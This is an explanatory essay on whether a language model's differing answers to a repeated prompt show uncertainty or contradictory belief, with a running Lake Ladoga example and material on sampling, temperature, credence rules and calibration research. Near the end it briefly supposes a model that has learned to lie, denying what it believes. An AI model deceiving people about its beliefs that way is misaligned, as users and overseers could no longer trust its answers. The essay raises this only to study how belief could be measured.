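# When a language model's varying answers express uncertainty and when they show inconsistent belief

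## How one prompt gets different answers

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. A program picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The picking usually involves chance, so the same model can answer the same question differently. Often only the wording changes, but sometimes one answer affirms what another denies. Some researchers take such disagreement as a sign that the model is unsure, while others take it as a sign that the model contradicts itself. Choosing between these interpretations requires a view about what, if anything, the model believes.

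Suppose, as a running example, that someone asks a model 100 times whether Lake Ladoga is deeper than Lake Onega, yes or no. Each run opens a new conversation, so the runs are independent. The model answers "yes", which is correct, 60 times and "no" 40 times. A model's *answer distribution* is the set of probabilities with which it gives each possible answer to one fixed prompt. A *split* is an answer distribution that puts substantial weight on incompatible answers. The count of 60 only estimates the underlying probability of a "yes". Its standard error is about five percentage points, so another 100 runs of the same model might well produce 55 or 66.

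For *Unstable Intelligence* (2025), Cicek, Ulu and colleagues asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each of 719 hypotheses from marketing and management journals was true or false. In the 2025 round, with GPT-5 mini, all ten verdicts were right for 72.9% of the hypotheses and all ten were wrong for 13.9%. The other 13% or so got mixed verdicts, down from about 20% with GPT-3.5 a year earlier. Mesut Cicek, the lead author, says in the Washington State University press release *AI gets a D*, "There were several cases where there were five true, five false."

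The study's headline figure, that more than a quarter of the hypotheses received at least one wrong verdict, combines consistent errors with varying answers. About half of those hypotheses received the wrong verdict every time. But ten repetitions can also miss variation when a model strongly favors one answer. A model that says "true" with probability 95% will say it all ten times in about 60% of such tests. It is also unclear from the article whether each repetition began a new conversation, so the runs may not have been independent.

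### Scores, probabilities and a draw

Models read and write *tokens*: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. For whatever text stands before it, the network computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of a token = exp(its score) ÷ the sum of exp(score) over all tokens

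*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy example with four candidate tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The exponentials of these scores are roughly 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. In the lake example, if the model answers immediately and "yes" and "no" take nearly all the probability, a 60/40 split means that "yes" scores about 0.41 higher than "no".

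The program then draws a token, a step that Keeling and Street (2024) compare to a weighted lottery in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. It generates a number between 0 and 1 and chooses "yes" if the number is below 0.6 and "no" otherwise.

Before the random draw, the model only does arithmetic, so the same network with the same prompt produces the same scores. It computes 60/40 in all hundred runs, and the draw alone determines which sixty come out "yes" and which forty come out "no". Even the draw is repeatable, because computers usually produce "random" numbers by a fixed procedure from a starting value, called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal supply code in which two copies of GPT-2, a small early model, start from the same seed and should write identical text, even though both are sampling.

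The program then appends the chosen token to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Keeling and Street give the example of the prompt "Who directed Fight Club?", for which a first draw may return "David" and a second, with "David" now part of the input, may return "Fincher". Once "no" has been drawn, the network computes every later token from a text that already contains that answer, and any explanation that follows will tend to support it. Two runs that differ at the first word may therefore end as fluent paragraphs with opposite conclusions. Because the number of possible texts is enormous (with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a continuation of only twenty tokens has about 10^94 possible forms), an answer distribution has to group texts by what they assert, so that "Yes", "Yes, it is" and "Ladoga is deeper" count as one answer.

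Whoever runs the model can change the probabilities before a token is drawn, usually with *temperature*, a setting that sharpens them (below 1) or flattens them (above 1). At temperature zero, the program always takes the token with the highest score. The lake question would then return "yes" a hundred times out of a hundred with the same underlying scores, so identical answers don't prove that the distribution is one-sided. Consistent answers at low temperatures call for the same caution, because those settings also favour agreement. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), models predicted a described person's survey answers ten times at temperature 0.2. The repeated answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 or higher on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement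 expected by chance. Even at this low temperature, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one survey item and 0.77 on the other.

The probabilities for a given prompt stay the same from run to run, with one exception. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change that order. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab that identifies changes in batch size, caused by varying server load, as the main reason model services fail to reproduce their own output. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the effect can change the chosen token even at temperature zero if the top two scores are close enough.

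Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured this variation by running the same prompts 50 times on several open models and recording the probabilities. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% by as much as 5%. The first figure makes the computation look slightly more stable than it is, because most of the recorded probabilities were close to zero, where the formula above damps any disturbance. Variation was largest for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, a range that includes the lake example. If rounding shifts the gap between the two scores by 0.1, a probability of 0.60 moves by more than two percentage points, while one of 0.99 moves by a tenth of a point. So a few of the hundred runs may have drawn from 58/42 or 62/38, which blurs the split slightly but doesn't explain it.

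### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This *chain of thought* consists of tokens like any others, and the program draws them in the same way. Hydari and Iqbal warn against picturing a network that wanders at random through inner paths of reasoning: in a standard network the chance enters with the tokens, and a long chain simply contains many draws. All hundred runs still begin from the same first-token probabilities. By the time a run reaches its "yes" or "no", however, it has its own page of reasoning behind it, and the probability of "yes" at that point differs from run to run. The overall probability is an average over everything the model might have written:

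P(yes) = the sum, over all possible chains of thought, of P(chain) × P(yes after that chain)

The same 60/40 split can therefore arise in different ways. Every chain of reasoning might end undecided, with a 60% chance of "yes" and a 40% chance of "no" when the model samples its answer. Or 60% of the chains might end with a near-certain "yes" and 40% with a near-certain "no", so that each run looks confident even though the runs disagree. We can't distinguish these cases by counting the final answers.

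Measurements suggest that the reasoning chain matters. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a study of models that reason about their own uncertainty, confidence on a single question varied noticeably more when the researchers sampled chains freely than when they held the chain and the answer fixed, though some variation remained even then. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes separate runs of one network as instances, and allows that they may come to hold different beliefs because they deliberated differently. It also found that evidence from one chain usually helped predict how the model would respond after another, so the instances have much in common. Asking what the model believes can therefore mean asking about the network or about a single run of it, and the answers may differ.

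For some leading commercial models, outsiders have to work from final answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out the temperature setting, and reasoning is always on in both models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, developers can set the temperature and see token probabilities only with reasoning switched off. In these cases, the practical way to estimate an answer distribution is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often each answer appears.

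### Belief, credence and calibration

A belief, in the ordinary sense, is a state of taking something to be true, which shows in what the believer says and does. A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A person with credence 0.6 that Ladoga is deeper thinks this somewhat more likely than not, and should welcome a bet on it at even odds. Keeling and Street note that people normally understand credences as real mental states that combine with preferences to cause behaviour. Whether language models have credences is disputed. Keeling and Street think it is plausible that they do, but find the evidence inconclusive.

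*Calibration*, the match between confidence and accuracy, is a separate property and easier to test. When a model is well calibrated, answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. We can call weather software well calibrated about rain without crediting it with beliefs about rain.

Developers first train a network to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which produces a *base model*. When a base model puts 60% on "yes", that is on its face a forecast that "yes" is the likelier continuation of the passage, and not obviously a credence about lakes. Developers then train most models further to follow instructions, often by rewarding preferred or correct answers, which produces a *post-trained model*, the kind behind familiar chatbots. Training with rewards adjusts the probabilities to earn reward rather than to predict text, so whatever connected them to facts about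 lakes in the base model may be lost in the chatbot.

### What the sixty and the forty might mean

At least five readings of the split are open:

- The model holds one uncertain belief, a credence of about 0.6 that Ladoga is deeper, and the frequencies express it.
- The model holds contradictory beliefs, that Ladoga is deeper and that it is not, and different runs bring out different ones.
- The question permits several answers, because its words have more than one sense or because it leaves something to choice, and each run settles on one of them.
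- The model imitates several speakers, some of whom would say "yes" and others "no", and the draws determine which of them a run continues.
- The forty "no" answers are accidents of generation, unlucky draws that the rest of the text then follows, and they reveal nothing about what the model believes.

Published work often starts from one of these readings. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) treats the distribution over sampled responses as representing the model's uncertainty, which is close to the first reading, though it grants that samples can vary for different reasons. Cicek and colleagues treat mixed verdicts as inconsistency, and describe a system that may call a statement false right after calling it true.

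The choice among the five readings may not matter much to someone who only wants to know whether to rely on a chatbot. A user who asks once sees only one of the possible answers, and if those answers disagree, the user has a problem under any of the readings. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, judged chatbots from this user's point of view in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. It put the same 22 questions to several chatbots over ten weeks of daily testing and made consistency one of its five criteria.

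Varying answers alone don't show that a model is incoherent or dishonest. Forty denials and sixty affirmations show contradictory beliefs only if each answer reports a belief. The forty denials were dishonest only if the model believed Ladoga was deeper and said otherwise. If it had a credence of 0.6 throughout, its beliefs were coherent, and the fault was that its unqualified answers hid its doubt. If it had no view about lakes at all, the denials were false but not dishonest or incoherent.

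Keeling and Street point out that researchers who want to build honest models aim for ones that report their own confidence faithfully, which presupposes that the models have some confidence to report. They cite a warning from Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could produce well-calibrated numbers merely by imitating a well-calibrated person. Those numbers would be accurate without reflecting the model's own state.

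## What separates an uncertain belief from contradictory beliefs

One can argue that the lake answers are contradictory. Let p be the proposition that Ladoga is deeper than Onega, and not-p its denial.

1. In sixty runs the model asserts p, and in forty it asserts not-p.
2. To assert something is to express a belief in it.
3. All hundred assertions come from one believer, whose beliefs stay the same throughout.
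4. Therefore the model believes both p and not-p.

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) describes holding contradictory beliefs at the same time as the simplest kind of incoherence. Its example is someone who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't. Someone who is uncertain about p can still be coherent. If their credence is 0.6 in p and 0.4 in not-p, the two add up to 1, which is all the rules of probability require of the pair.

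The argument assumes that the model asserts things, which is doubtful for a base model. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas a base model's internal states are defective only if they predict text badly. Since the training text contradicts itself, a base model that reproduces the contradictions is predicting well. They call such a model arational, like a toaster, rather than irrational. They think training for truthfulness can give a model beliefs, and with them an obligation to be consistent. The argument is therefore more likely to work for a chatbot.

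### One believer or many

Each run is a separate conversation, but all of them use the same network weights, the numbers fixed in training. A person who says "yes" on Monday and "no" on Tuesday may have changed their mind in between. The network doesn't change between runs, so any beliefs it had in the first run are still there in the hundredth.

This weakens the claim that each answer expresses a belief, even though it seems to help the argument. If the model answers immediately, a "yes" run and a "no" run differ only in the random draw, so the forty "no" answers can't express a belief that was missing in the other sixty runs. Nor do the counts show that the model held both beliefs in every run, because a single state that gives weight to both answers predicts the same counts.

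If the model reasons before answering, we might treat each run as a separate believer. Suppose 60 of 100 runs accept p and 40 accept not-p. These believers disagree with each other, as a hundred people might, but none of them is inconsistent, because none accepts both p and not-p.

### What one answer expresses

Keeling and Street point out that a model's report of its confidence is only one of several it could have given, and the same is true of a "yes" or "no" answer. A single "no" shows only that "no" had some probability, which could have been 40% or 95%.

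Varying answers are normal on one account of human belief. In *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, Icard develops the hypothesis that people carry an intuitive model of the world and draw samples from it. A person's degree of belief in an event is then roughly the proportion of samples in which the event would occur. For example, most people think a room is more likely to contain a stove once they are told it contains a sink. On this hypothesis, that is because stoves now appear in more of their samples. A single sample is therefore not enough to determine a person's degree of belief.

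Icard counts a tendency as a degree of belief only if it captures how plausible things look from the subject's point of view, responds to evidence, and combines with the subject's desires to guide choices. A model that says "yes" sixty times in a hundred has a tendency, but the counts alone don't show that the tendency meets these conditions.

Edward Vul and Harold Pashler's *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008) offers some evidence that people's answers behave like samples. They asked people eight questions whose answers were percentages, such as what share of the world's airports is in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. One group guessed again immediately and another three weeks later. In both groups, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Measuring the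 crowd within again* (2014), using a plan registered in advance. Among 471 students who guessed again immediately, the mean squared error was 589 for the first guess, 615 for the second and 541 for the average. Among 140 who waited three weeks, the figures were 517, 589 and 467.

Part of this gain is arithmetic. For any two guesses,

squared error of the average = mean of the two squared errors − (difference between the guesses)² ÷ 4

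so averaging must beat the mean of the two errors whenever the guesses differ. It need not beat the better guess, though, and here it did. The second guesses were worse on the whole, yet they still contained something useful that the first ones had left out. In the original study the gain over the first guess was also larger after three weeks, which fits the idea that the delay made the samples more independent. That difference did not replicate: Steegen and colleagues found a gain of 50 points with the delay and 48 without.

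The share of airports can't be both 25% and 35%, but it would be odd to accuse the students of contradicting themselves, because they had been asked to guess. Similarly, a prompt that allows only "yes" or "no" makes a model give an unqualified answer even though it may only lean one way. The experiment doesn't establish how people's beliefs are organised, however. The students had to give a different second answer, so it doesn't measure how much people's answers vary on their own. Averaging would also help a person who had two conflicting opinions, each partly right.

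### Reversals within one conversation

Suppose a model writes in the first paragraph of an answer that Lake Ladoga is deeper than Lake Onega, and in the fourth that Onega is deeper. The first statement was part of the model's input when it wrote the second, and the answer presents both as true. Because both come from a single run, we don't have to decide whether separate runs count as one believer.

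If a model makes two conflicting statements in one text but writes between them that the first was a mistake, we would call this a change of mind. Hofweber and colleagues likewise distinguish the coherence of beliefs held at one time from the revision of beliefs over time. A reversal without such a retraction is better evidence of inconsistency than disagreement between runs, but it doesn't prove that the model has contradictory beliefs, because one unlucky sample late in the text could cause it. This can be tested by quoting both statements back to the model in several copies of the conversation. If the model retracts the same statement in every copy, a slip is the more likely explanation.

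### Asking about the negation

It is tempting to look for incoherence in the answer distribution itself. We could take the 60% as the model's credence in p and the 40% as its credence in not-p, and check that they add up to 1. But they always will. Each run produces one "yes" or one "no", so the shares total 100% however confused the model is. (If it sometimes refuses to answer, leaving out the refusals restores the total.)

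To learn a model's credence in not-p, we have to ask it about not-p. Hofweber and colleagues define credence through a model's probability of saying "yes" rather than "no". They note that a rational believer who tends to reject p should tend equally to accept not-p, but that their definition doesn't guarantee this. They add that a model trained on sufficiently contradictory text could have credences above 50% in both p and not-p.

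The test uses two prompts, each run in a hundred new conversations: "Is it true that Ladoga is deeper than Onega?" and "Is it false that Ladoga is deeper than Onega?" If the shares of "yes" answers, a for the first prompt and b for the second, express coherent credences, then a + b = 1.

If a model affirms a claim in 60% of runs and its negation in 40%, the two rates sum to 1 and fit a credence of 0.6 in the claim. If it affirms the negation in 65% of runs instead, the rates sum to 1.25 and don't fit any single credence. With a hundred runs of each prompt, the standard error of the sum is about 0.07, so chance is unlikely to explain a sum of 1.25 but could easily explain one of 1.05.

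Before we conclude that the model's beliefs are incoherent, we should consider a duller explanation, which is that the model likes to say "yes". Suppose that in a fraction k of runs it says "yes" whatever the question, and that otherwise it answers in proportion to a coherent credence c. Then

a = k + (1 − k)c

b = k + (1 − k)(1 − c)

and adding the two gives a + b = 1 + k. With 60% and 65%, k is 0.25 and c comes out at about 0.47. On this explanation the model has a perfectly coherent credence, which leans slightly *against* Ladoga even though the model said "yes" to Ladoga in most runs.

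A habit of saying "yes" can explain almost any pair of shares that sums to more than 1, because we can adjust two unknowns, bias and credence, to fit the two numbers. We therefore need other questions to test this explanation. If the habit is general, it should add a similar excess when we ask about rivers or chemistry, and the excess should disappear when we ask "Which lake is deeper, Ladoga or Onega?" If the excess appears only for this pair of lakes and persists when the format changes, the habit is a poor explanation and incoherence is a better one.

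Suppose a model says "yes" to both prompts in every run. Its answers never vary, but they contradict each other every time. If it answers immediately, it may be the 60/65 model with the temperature at zero, since "yes" is the likelier answer to both prompts. Here too we should check whether the model has a habit of saying "yes", by asking whether Ladoga is in Brazil. If it says "yes" to that as well, its answers are not evidence of what it believes. If it says "no" to that and to other plain falsehoods, the case for a real inconsistency about the lakes becomes much stronger.

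Variation is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for inconsistency. A model can vary and be coherent, and it can contradict itself without varying at all:

| | The two sets of answers fit together | The two sets of answers conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers vary between runs** | "True?" 60% yes, "False?" 40% yes. Fits a credence of 0.6. | "True?" 60% yes, "False?" 65% yes. Incoherent credences, or a bias towards "yes". |
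| **Answers never vary** | "True?" 100% yes, "False?" 0% yes. Fits a settled belief. | "True?" 100% yes, "False?" 100% yes. Inconsistent belief, or a habit of saying "yes". |

Answers that fit the left-hand column are not enough to show that a model holds an uncertain belief. A model that ignored the question and answered at random would say "yes" half the time to each prompt and pass the test. A set of beliefs can also be contradictory even when every pair in it is consistent.

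### An early study that measured both

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) distinguished uncertainty from inconsistency in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, a survey of 28 models. They gave each model 687 moral scenarios with an obvious answer, such as whether a driver should wait for a pedestrian, and 680 without one, such as whether to help a dying parent who asks to end her life. They presented each scenario in six forms, combining three question templates with both orders of the two possible actions. They sampled each form five times for the obvious scenarios and ten times for the others, at temperature 1.

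They measured uncertainty with *entropy*, which for two options is 0 when a model always chooses the same one and 1 when it chooses each half the time. An 80/20 split scores about 0.7. They computed the entropy separately for each question form and averaged the results. For inconsistency, they measured how far the answer distributions for the six forms lay from their common average. These quantities are the two parts of a single total:

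entropy of all answers pooled = average entropy within a form + divergence between forms

Two models can have the same pooled counts, choosing each action half the time, but differ in where their entropy lies. One splits 50/50 on every question form, so all of its entropy is within forms. The other always chooses the first action on three of the six forms and always the second on the other three, so all of its entropy is between forms.

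The models showed both uncertainty and inconsistency. Six of the smallest had unusually high pooled entropy even on the obvious scenarios. Three of them, from OpenAI, were fairly certain on any one form of a question but changed their choice when the order of the actions or the template changed. The other three, from Google and BigScience, were consistent across forms but uncertain on each. On the ambiguous scenarios, most models were uncertain, as expected, but several of the largest, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, showed clear preferences.

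Swapping the order of the actions works much like asking about the negation. A model that always picks the first action listed would look completely certain on every form, and only the swap would show that its choice depends on the order. Scherrer and colleagues find models that are certain but inconsistent hard to interpret, since they seem to hold definite beliefs that change with the wording. Because the samples are small, uncertainty can also register as inconsistency. With five answers per form, a model that chose between the two actions at random with equal probability would show a divergence of about 0.14 by chance, though this is well below the researchers' threshold of 0.4. A model's choice of action may also reflect its preferences more than its beliefs.

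Later work tests the consistency of models' choices in other ways. *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (2024) gave four models 472 moral scenarios in Chinese, then drew them into debates to test how firmly they held their choices. ChatGPT and Gemini mostly kept theirs, while the Chinese models Ernie and ChatGLM were more equivocal. A review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), reports later findings that models have low moral consistency and that there is a systematic gap between the principles they state and their judgments in particular cases. Resampling a single prompt would miss that gap, because a model can state the same principle every time and still consistently make a judgment that violates it.

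### Conflicting beliefs in separate compartments

The negation test can't rule out the possibility that a model holds contradictory beliefs in separate compartments. A model might have one compartment that is certain of p and another that is certain of not-p, with the first producing the answers in 60% of runs. It would say "yes" 60% of the time when asked whether p is true and 40% of the time when asked whether p is false, so it would pass the test exactly as a model with a single credence of 0.6 would. The same holds for any mix of compartments whose credences are each coherent, because a weighted average of coherent credences is itself coherent.

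Philosophers have proposed such compartments in people too. Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators*, recalls believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs are consistent, but all three can't be true. Lewis thought his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, and that "different fragments came into action in different situations." He never believed the conjunction of all three, because no single fragment contained it. When he put the fragments together, he concluded that the street and the railroad both ran northeast–southwest.

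Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, explains what behaviour justifies calling someone's beliefs fragmented. Lewis would point north at right angles to the street when he was on it, and along the track when he was on the train. He never behaved like someone who thought Princeton was geometrically impossible. He steered sensibly by different maps in different places, so Egan compares his beliefs to an atlas. The theory has to specify both the maps and when the person uses each one, for instance by pairing each set of credences with a type of situation. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* builds a similar decision theory, in which one mind has several credence functions, each tied to its own condition of choice.

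When a model gives different answers to one fixed prompt, the differences in situation that make Lewis's case convincing are missing. If the model answers immediately, it has the same text and the same task in all hundred runs. We could still say that one fragment was active in run 17 and another in run 18, but this would only repeat that the model answered "yes" in run 17 and "no" in run 18. Egan, citing Elga and Rayo, warns that if we may cut fragments as finely as we like, we can fit them to any behaviour without explaining it.

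The reasoning a model writes before its answer could help distinguish uncertainty from contradictory beliefs. Suppose a model is asked many times whether Lake Ladoga is deeper than Lake Onega. When its reasoning begins with depth measurements, it nearly always answers "yes", and when it begins with how glaciers carved the two basins, it nearly always answers "no". An observer could then predict the answer from the opening lines. Schwarz adds in *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)* that beliefs stored in different places are fragmented only if the division shows in behaviour. Some actions must be best explained by a belief in P, and others, in different contexts, by the absence of that belief. So if the model's beliefs are fragmented, reasoning that begins with glaciers should also lead it to give Onega the greater depth in metres, and to choose Onega when asked where to test a diving robot in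 deep water.

The order of the questions matters in such an experiment, because a model tends to support an answer it has already given. The researcher should stop each run before the model answers, make several copies of it, and put a different question to each copy. If the copies agree with one another and disagree with copies taken from another opening, that is some evidence for compartments. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found overlap between chains, which suggests that any compartments would not be sealed off from each other.

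Models that are certain on each question form but change their answer between forms seem more likely to hold contradictory beliefs, since the wording could determine which belief they use. But in the small OpenAI models that Scherrer and colleagues examined, the answers changed with the order of the options and the question template, which looks more like a habit of answering than two views about what is right.

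Some philosophers reject belief fragments even in people. Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that the term doesn't refer to anything psychological in the contexts where philosophers usually use it. The experiment with copied runs wouldn't fully answer that objection, because it could show that the opening of a chain selects the answers that follow, but not whether what it selects should be called a belief.

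## Turning answer frequencies into degrees of belief

Researchers who count a model's answers usually want to estimate its confidence. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 runs out of 100, they infer that it is about 95% confident that he directed the film. If it names Fincher in 40 runs, Sofia Coppola in 35 and Quentin Tarantino in 25, they infer that it is about 40% confident that Fincher did. Keeling and Street, who give these examples, point out that such inferences need a *bridge rule* for deciding which credence to attribute to a model, given the probabilities of its answers.

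If every reply to the lake question is "yes" or "no", we can take 60% "yes" to mean a credence of 0.6. But a model that answers freely will also agree in other words, hedge and refuse. Suppose it says "yes" with probability 0.45, agrees in other words ("indeed", "it is") with probability 0.05, says "no" with probability 0.30, says "probably" with probability 0.12, and declines to answer with probability 0.08. What is its credence that Ladoga is deeper?

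### Three rules and a definition

Keeling and Street formulate three bridge rules and reject all of them. Under the *simple* rule, the credence is the probability of the token "yes", here 0.45. They object that "sure" and "absolutely" affirm the proposition just as well, so there is no reason to count only "yes".

The *additive* rule counts every token that means "yes", which gives 0.50. But some probability always goes to tokens that neither affirm nor deny (their examples are "triangle" and "Basingstoke"), so the totals for "yes" and "no" add up to less than 1. Refusals make this worse. If a chatbot declined the lake question in 90% of runs, the additive rule could not give it a credence above 0.10, even if it said "yes" every time it answered.

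The *normalised* rule divides the probability of assent by the probability of assent or denial together. Here that is 0.50 ÷ 0.80, or 0.625.

Hofweber and colleagues defend essentially this last calculation as a definition of credence for language models. They start from what they call the Minimal Assent Connection, the idea that a model's strength of belief in p shows in how likely it is to say "yes" when asked whether p is the case. They then define

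as(p) = the total probability of all assenting replies to "Is it the case that p?"

ds(p) = the total probability of all dissenting replies to the same question

cr(p) = as(p) ÷ (as(p) + ds(p))

The assenting replies include whole sentences, such as "I couldn't agree more", as well as single tokens, so nobody could list them all. Hofweber and colleagues therefore offer a *yes/no approximation* that uses only the probabilities of "yes" and "no". In the example it gives 0.45 ÷ 0.75, or 0.60. How closely it matches the full definition depends on the model. Forcing the model to choose between "yes" and "no" would avoid the problem, but it would change either the prompt or the model, and they wanted a definition that applies to any model as it is.

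| Rule | Calculation | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Additive | 0.45 + 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Yes/no approximation | 0.45 ÷ 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Normalised | 0.50 ÷ 0.80 | 0.625 |
| Normalised, with "probably" as assent | 0.62 ÷ 0.92 | about 0.67 |

Someone who can't see the probabilities can estimate them by running the prompt a hundred times and sorting the replies into assents, denials, hedges and refusals. The standard error of the result is about 0.05 under any of these rules, but the results differ by as much as 0.22 from one rule to another. In this example, the choice of rule therefore matters much more than sampling error.

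### The trouble with "probably"

The last row of the table comes from Keeling and Street's objection to the normalised rule. The rule counts "yes" and "no" because they express attitudes to the proposition, and leaves out "triangle" because it doesn't. But "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure" express attitudes too, so by the same reasoning they should count.

It is hard to say how to count hedged answers. If we treat "probably" as assent, we get 0.67, but this gives a hedge the same weight as a flat "yes". We could instead score "yes" as 1, "no" as 0 and "probably" as, say, 0.7, which gives 0.584 ÷ 0.92, or about 0.63. But the 0.7 is arbitrary, and this method treats each "yes" as a report of certainty, even though we counted answers because a single "yes" might come from a model that only leans that way. Keeling and Street describe the difficulty in terms of two scales, how likely the model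 is to give a reply and how much confidence the reply expresses. There is no obvious way to combine them.

Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out hedges. They think a rational speaker should say "I am certain" of a claim only when its credence in that claim is very high. To check whether a model does this, we have to measure its credence without relying on such words. So they would split "I am quite sure that p" into an assent to p and a comment on the speaker's own state, and count only the assent.

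That is reasonable for "I am quite sure", but "probably" is harder to split, because removing the hedge may leave no assent. Suppose a model answers the lake question with "probably" in 98 runs and "yes" in two, and never says "no". If hedged answers are left out, its credence is 2 ÷ 2, or 1, even though 98 of its 100 replies expressed some doubt. As a model gets better at putting its uncertainty into words, this definition counts fewer of its replies.

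Keeling and Street raise another objection, which applies even to a rule that handles hedges well. "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" mean the same thing, but a model can give different probabilities for them, so it is arbitrary to use one rather than the other to measure the model's credence. We could average over many wordings, but they reply that we would need a separate reason to think the average reveals the credence. Hofweber and colleagues use one form of question, "Is it the case that p?", which makes the definition precise but doesn't show that this form is better than others.

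They also restrict their definition to "revealed" belief, meaning belief shown in answers to questions. If a model had learned to lie, it might say "no" in 95% of runs while believing that Ladoga is deeper, and its credence in that claim would be 0.05 under the definition. To call this a lie, we would need a way to identify the model's beliefs independently of the text it produces. Hofweber and colleagues are unsure whether there is one.

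### Temperature and truncation

All these rules take the probabilities as given, but the person running the model can change them. With a temperature T, the formula for turning scores into probabilities becomes

probability of a token = exp(its score ÷ T) ÷ the sum of exp(score ÷ T) over all tokens

When there are only two possible answers, this has a simple effect on the odds:

odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

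A 60/40 split at temperature 1 means odds of 1.5 to 1. At temperature 0.5 the odds are 1.5 squared, or 2.25, and the split becomes about 69/31. At temperature 2 it is about 55/45, and at 0.1 it is about 98/2. If we equated credence with answer frequency, changing the temperature could make the same model almost certain about Lake Ladoga or close to undecided. Keeling and Street object that a model's credences, if it has any, should be encoded in its weights, which temperature does not change.

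The formula for the odds does not apply to the final answer of a model that reasons before answering, because the temperature also changes which chains of thought the model writes. Suppose 60% of chains start with glaciers and end in "no" 55% of the time, while the other 40% start with depth measurements and end in "yes" 82.5% of the time. Overall, the model answers "yes" 60% of the time. If we treat the opening and the answer as one draw each, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the share of "yes" to about 57%, whereas the formula gives 69%. At temperature zero, the model always starts with glaciers and answers "no".

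*Truncation* also changes the frequencies. In top-k sampling, the program draws only from the k most likely tokens. In top-p sampling, it draws from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities together exceed a threshold p. Suppose a model answers immediately and gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%. With a threshold of 0.5, it never outputs "no", because "yes" alone exceeds the threshold. Even a mild threshold of 0.95 would make a 96/4 split produce the same answer every time, so it helps to check this setting before looking for rare contradicting answers.

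Keeling and Street think that a temperature of 1 with no truncation (a top-p threshold of 1) isn't an arbitrary choice of settings. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error in its predictions of real text, typically with the temperature at 1. The probabilities at that temperature are therefore the estimates the network learned, and other temperatures distort them. Truncation distorts them too. With these settings, the hundred runs sample answers according to the learned probabilities.

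### Does temperature 1 suit a chatbot?

This argument fits base models well. It is weaker for post-trained models, because training with rewards adjusts the probabilities for a different purpose. There may still be a natural temperature, in the sense of the one the developer intended. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0, because the models' reasoning is optimised for it, and warns that lower values can cause looping or worse performance. But a model's answer frequencies may not match its confidence at the temperature where it reasons best.

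Some researchers choose the temperature by calibration instead. They take questions with known answers and find the temperature at which the model's probabilities best match its accuracy. This temperature is often well above 1. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found a value of 3.3 for Google's Gemma 3 12B on 40,000 two-choice questions about latitude. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for models that moderate content, the best values for general-purpose models ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. With two possible answers, a probability of 95% at temperature 1 falls to 75% at 2.7, 71% at 3.3 and 58% at 9.0.

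But no single temperature seems right for a model in all cases. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) concludes that proper calibration requires a different temperature for each dataset. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, found that fitting one temperature consistently improved confidence scores for groups of answers with the same meaning, while commonly used fixed temperatures performed poorly. Changing the temperature doesn't always help. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of scientific questions, models at temperature 1 put nearly all the probability on a single answer token. The gaps between token scores were so large that the remaining differences were mostly noise, and rescaling them couldn't produce a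 useful measure of confidence.

The high temperatures are also useful only for rescaling probabilities that a researcher can read directly. We can't run a model at a temperature of 3.3 and count its answers, because much of its output may be unusable. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) found that for most models the share of valid outputs held steady up to 1.5 and collapsed beyond it.

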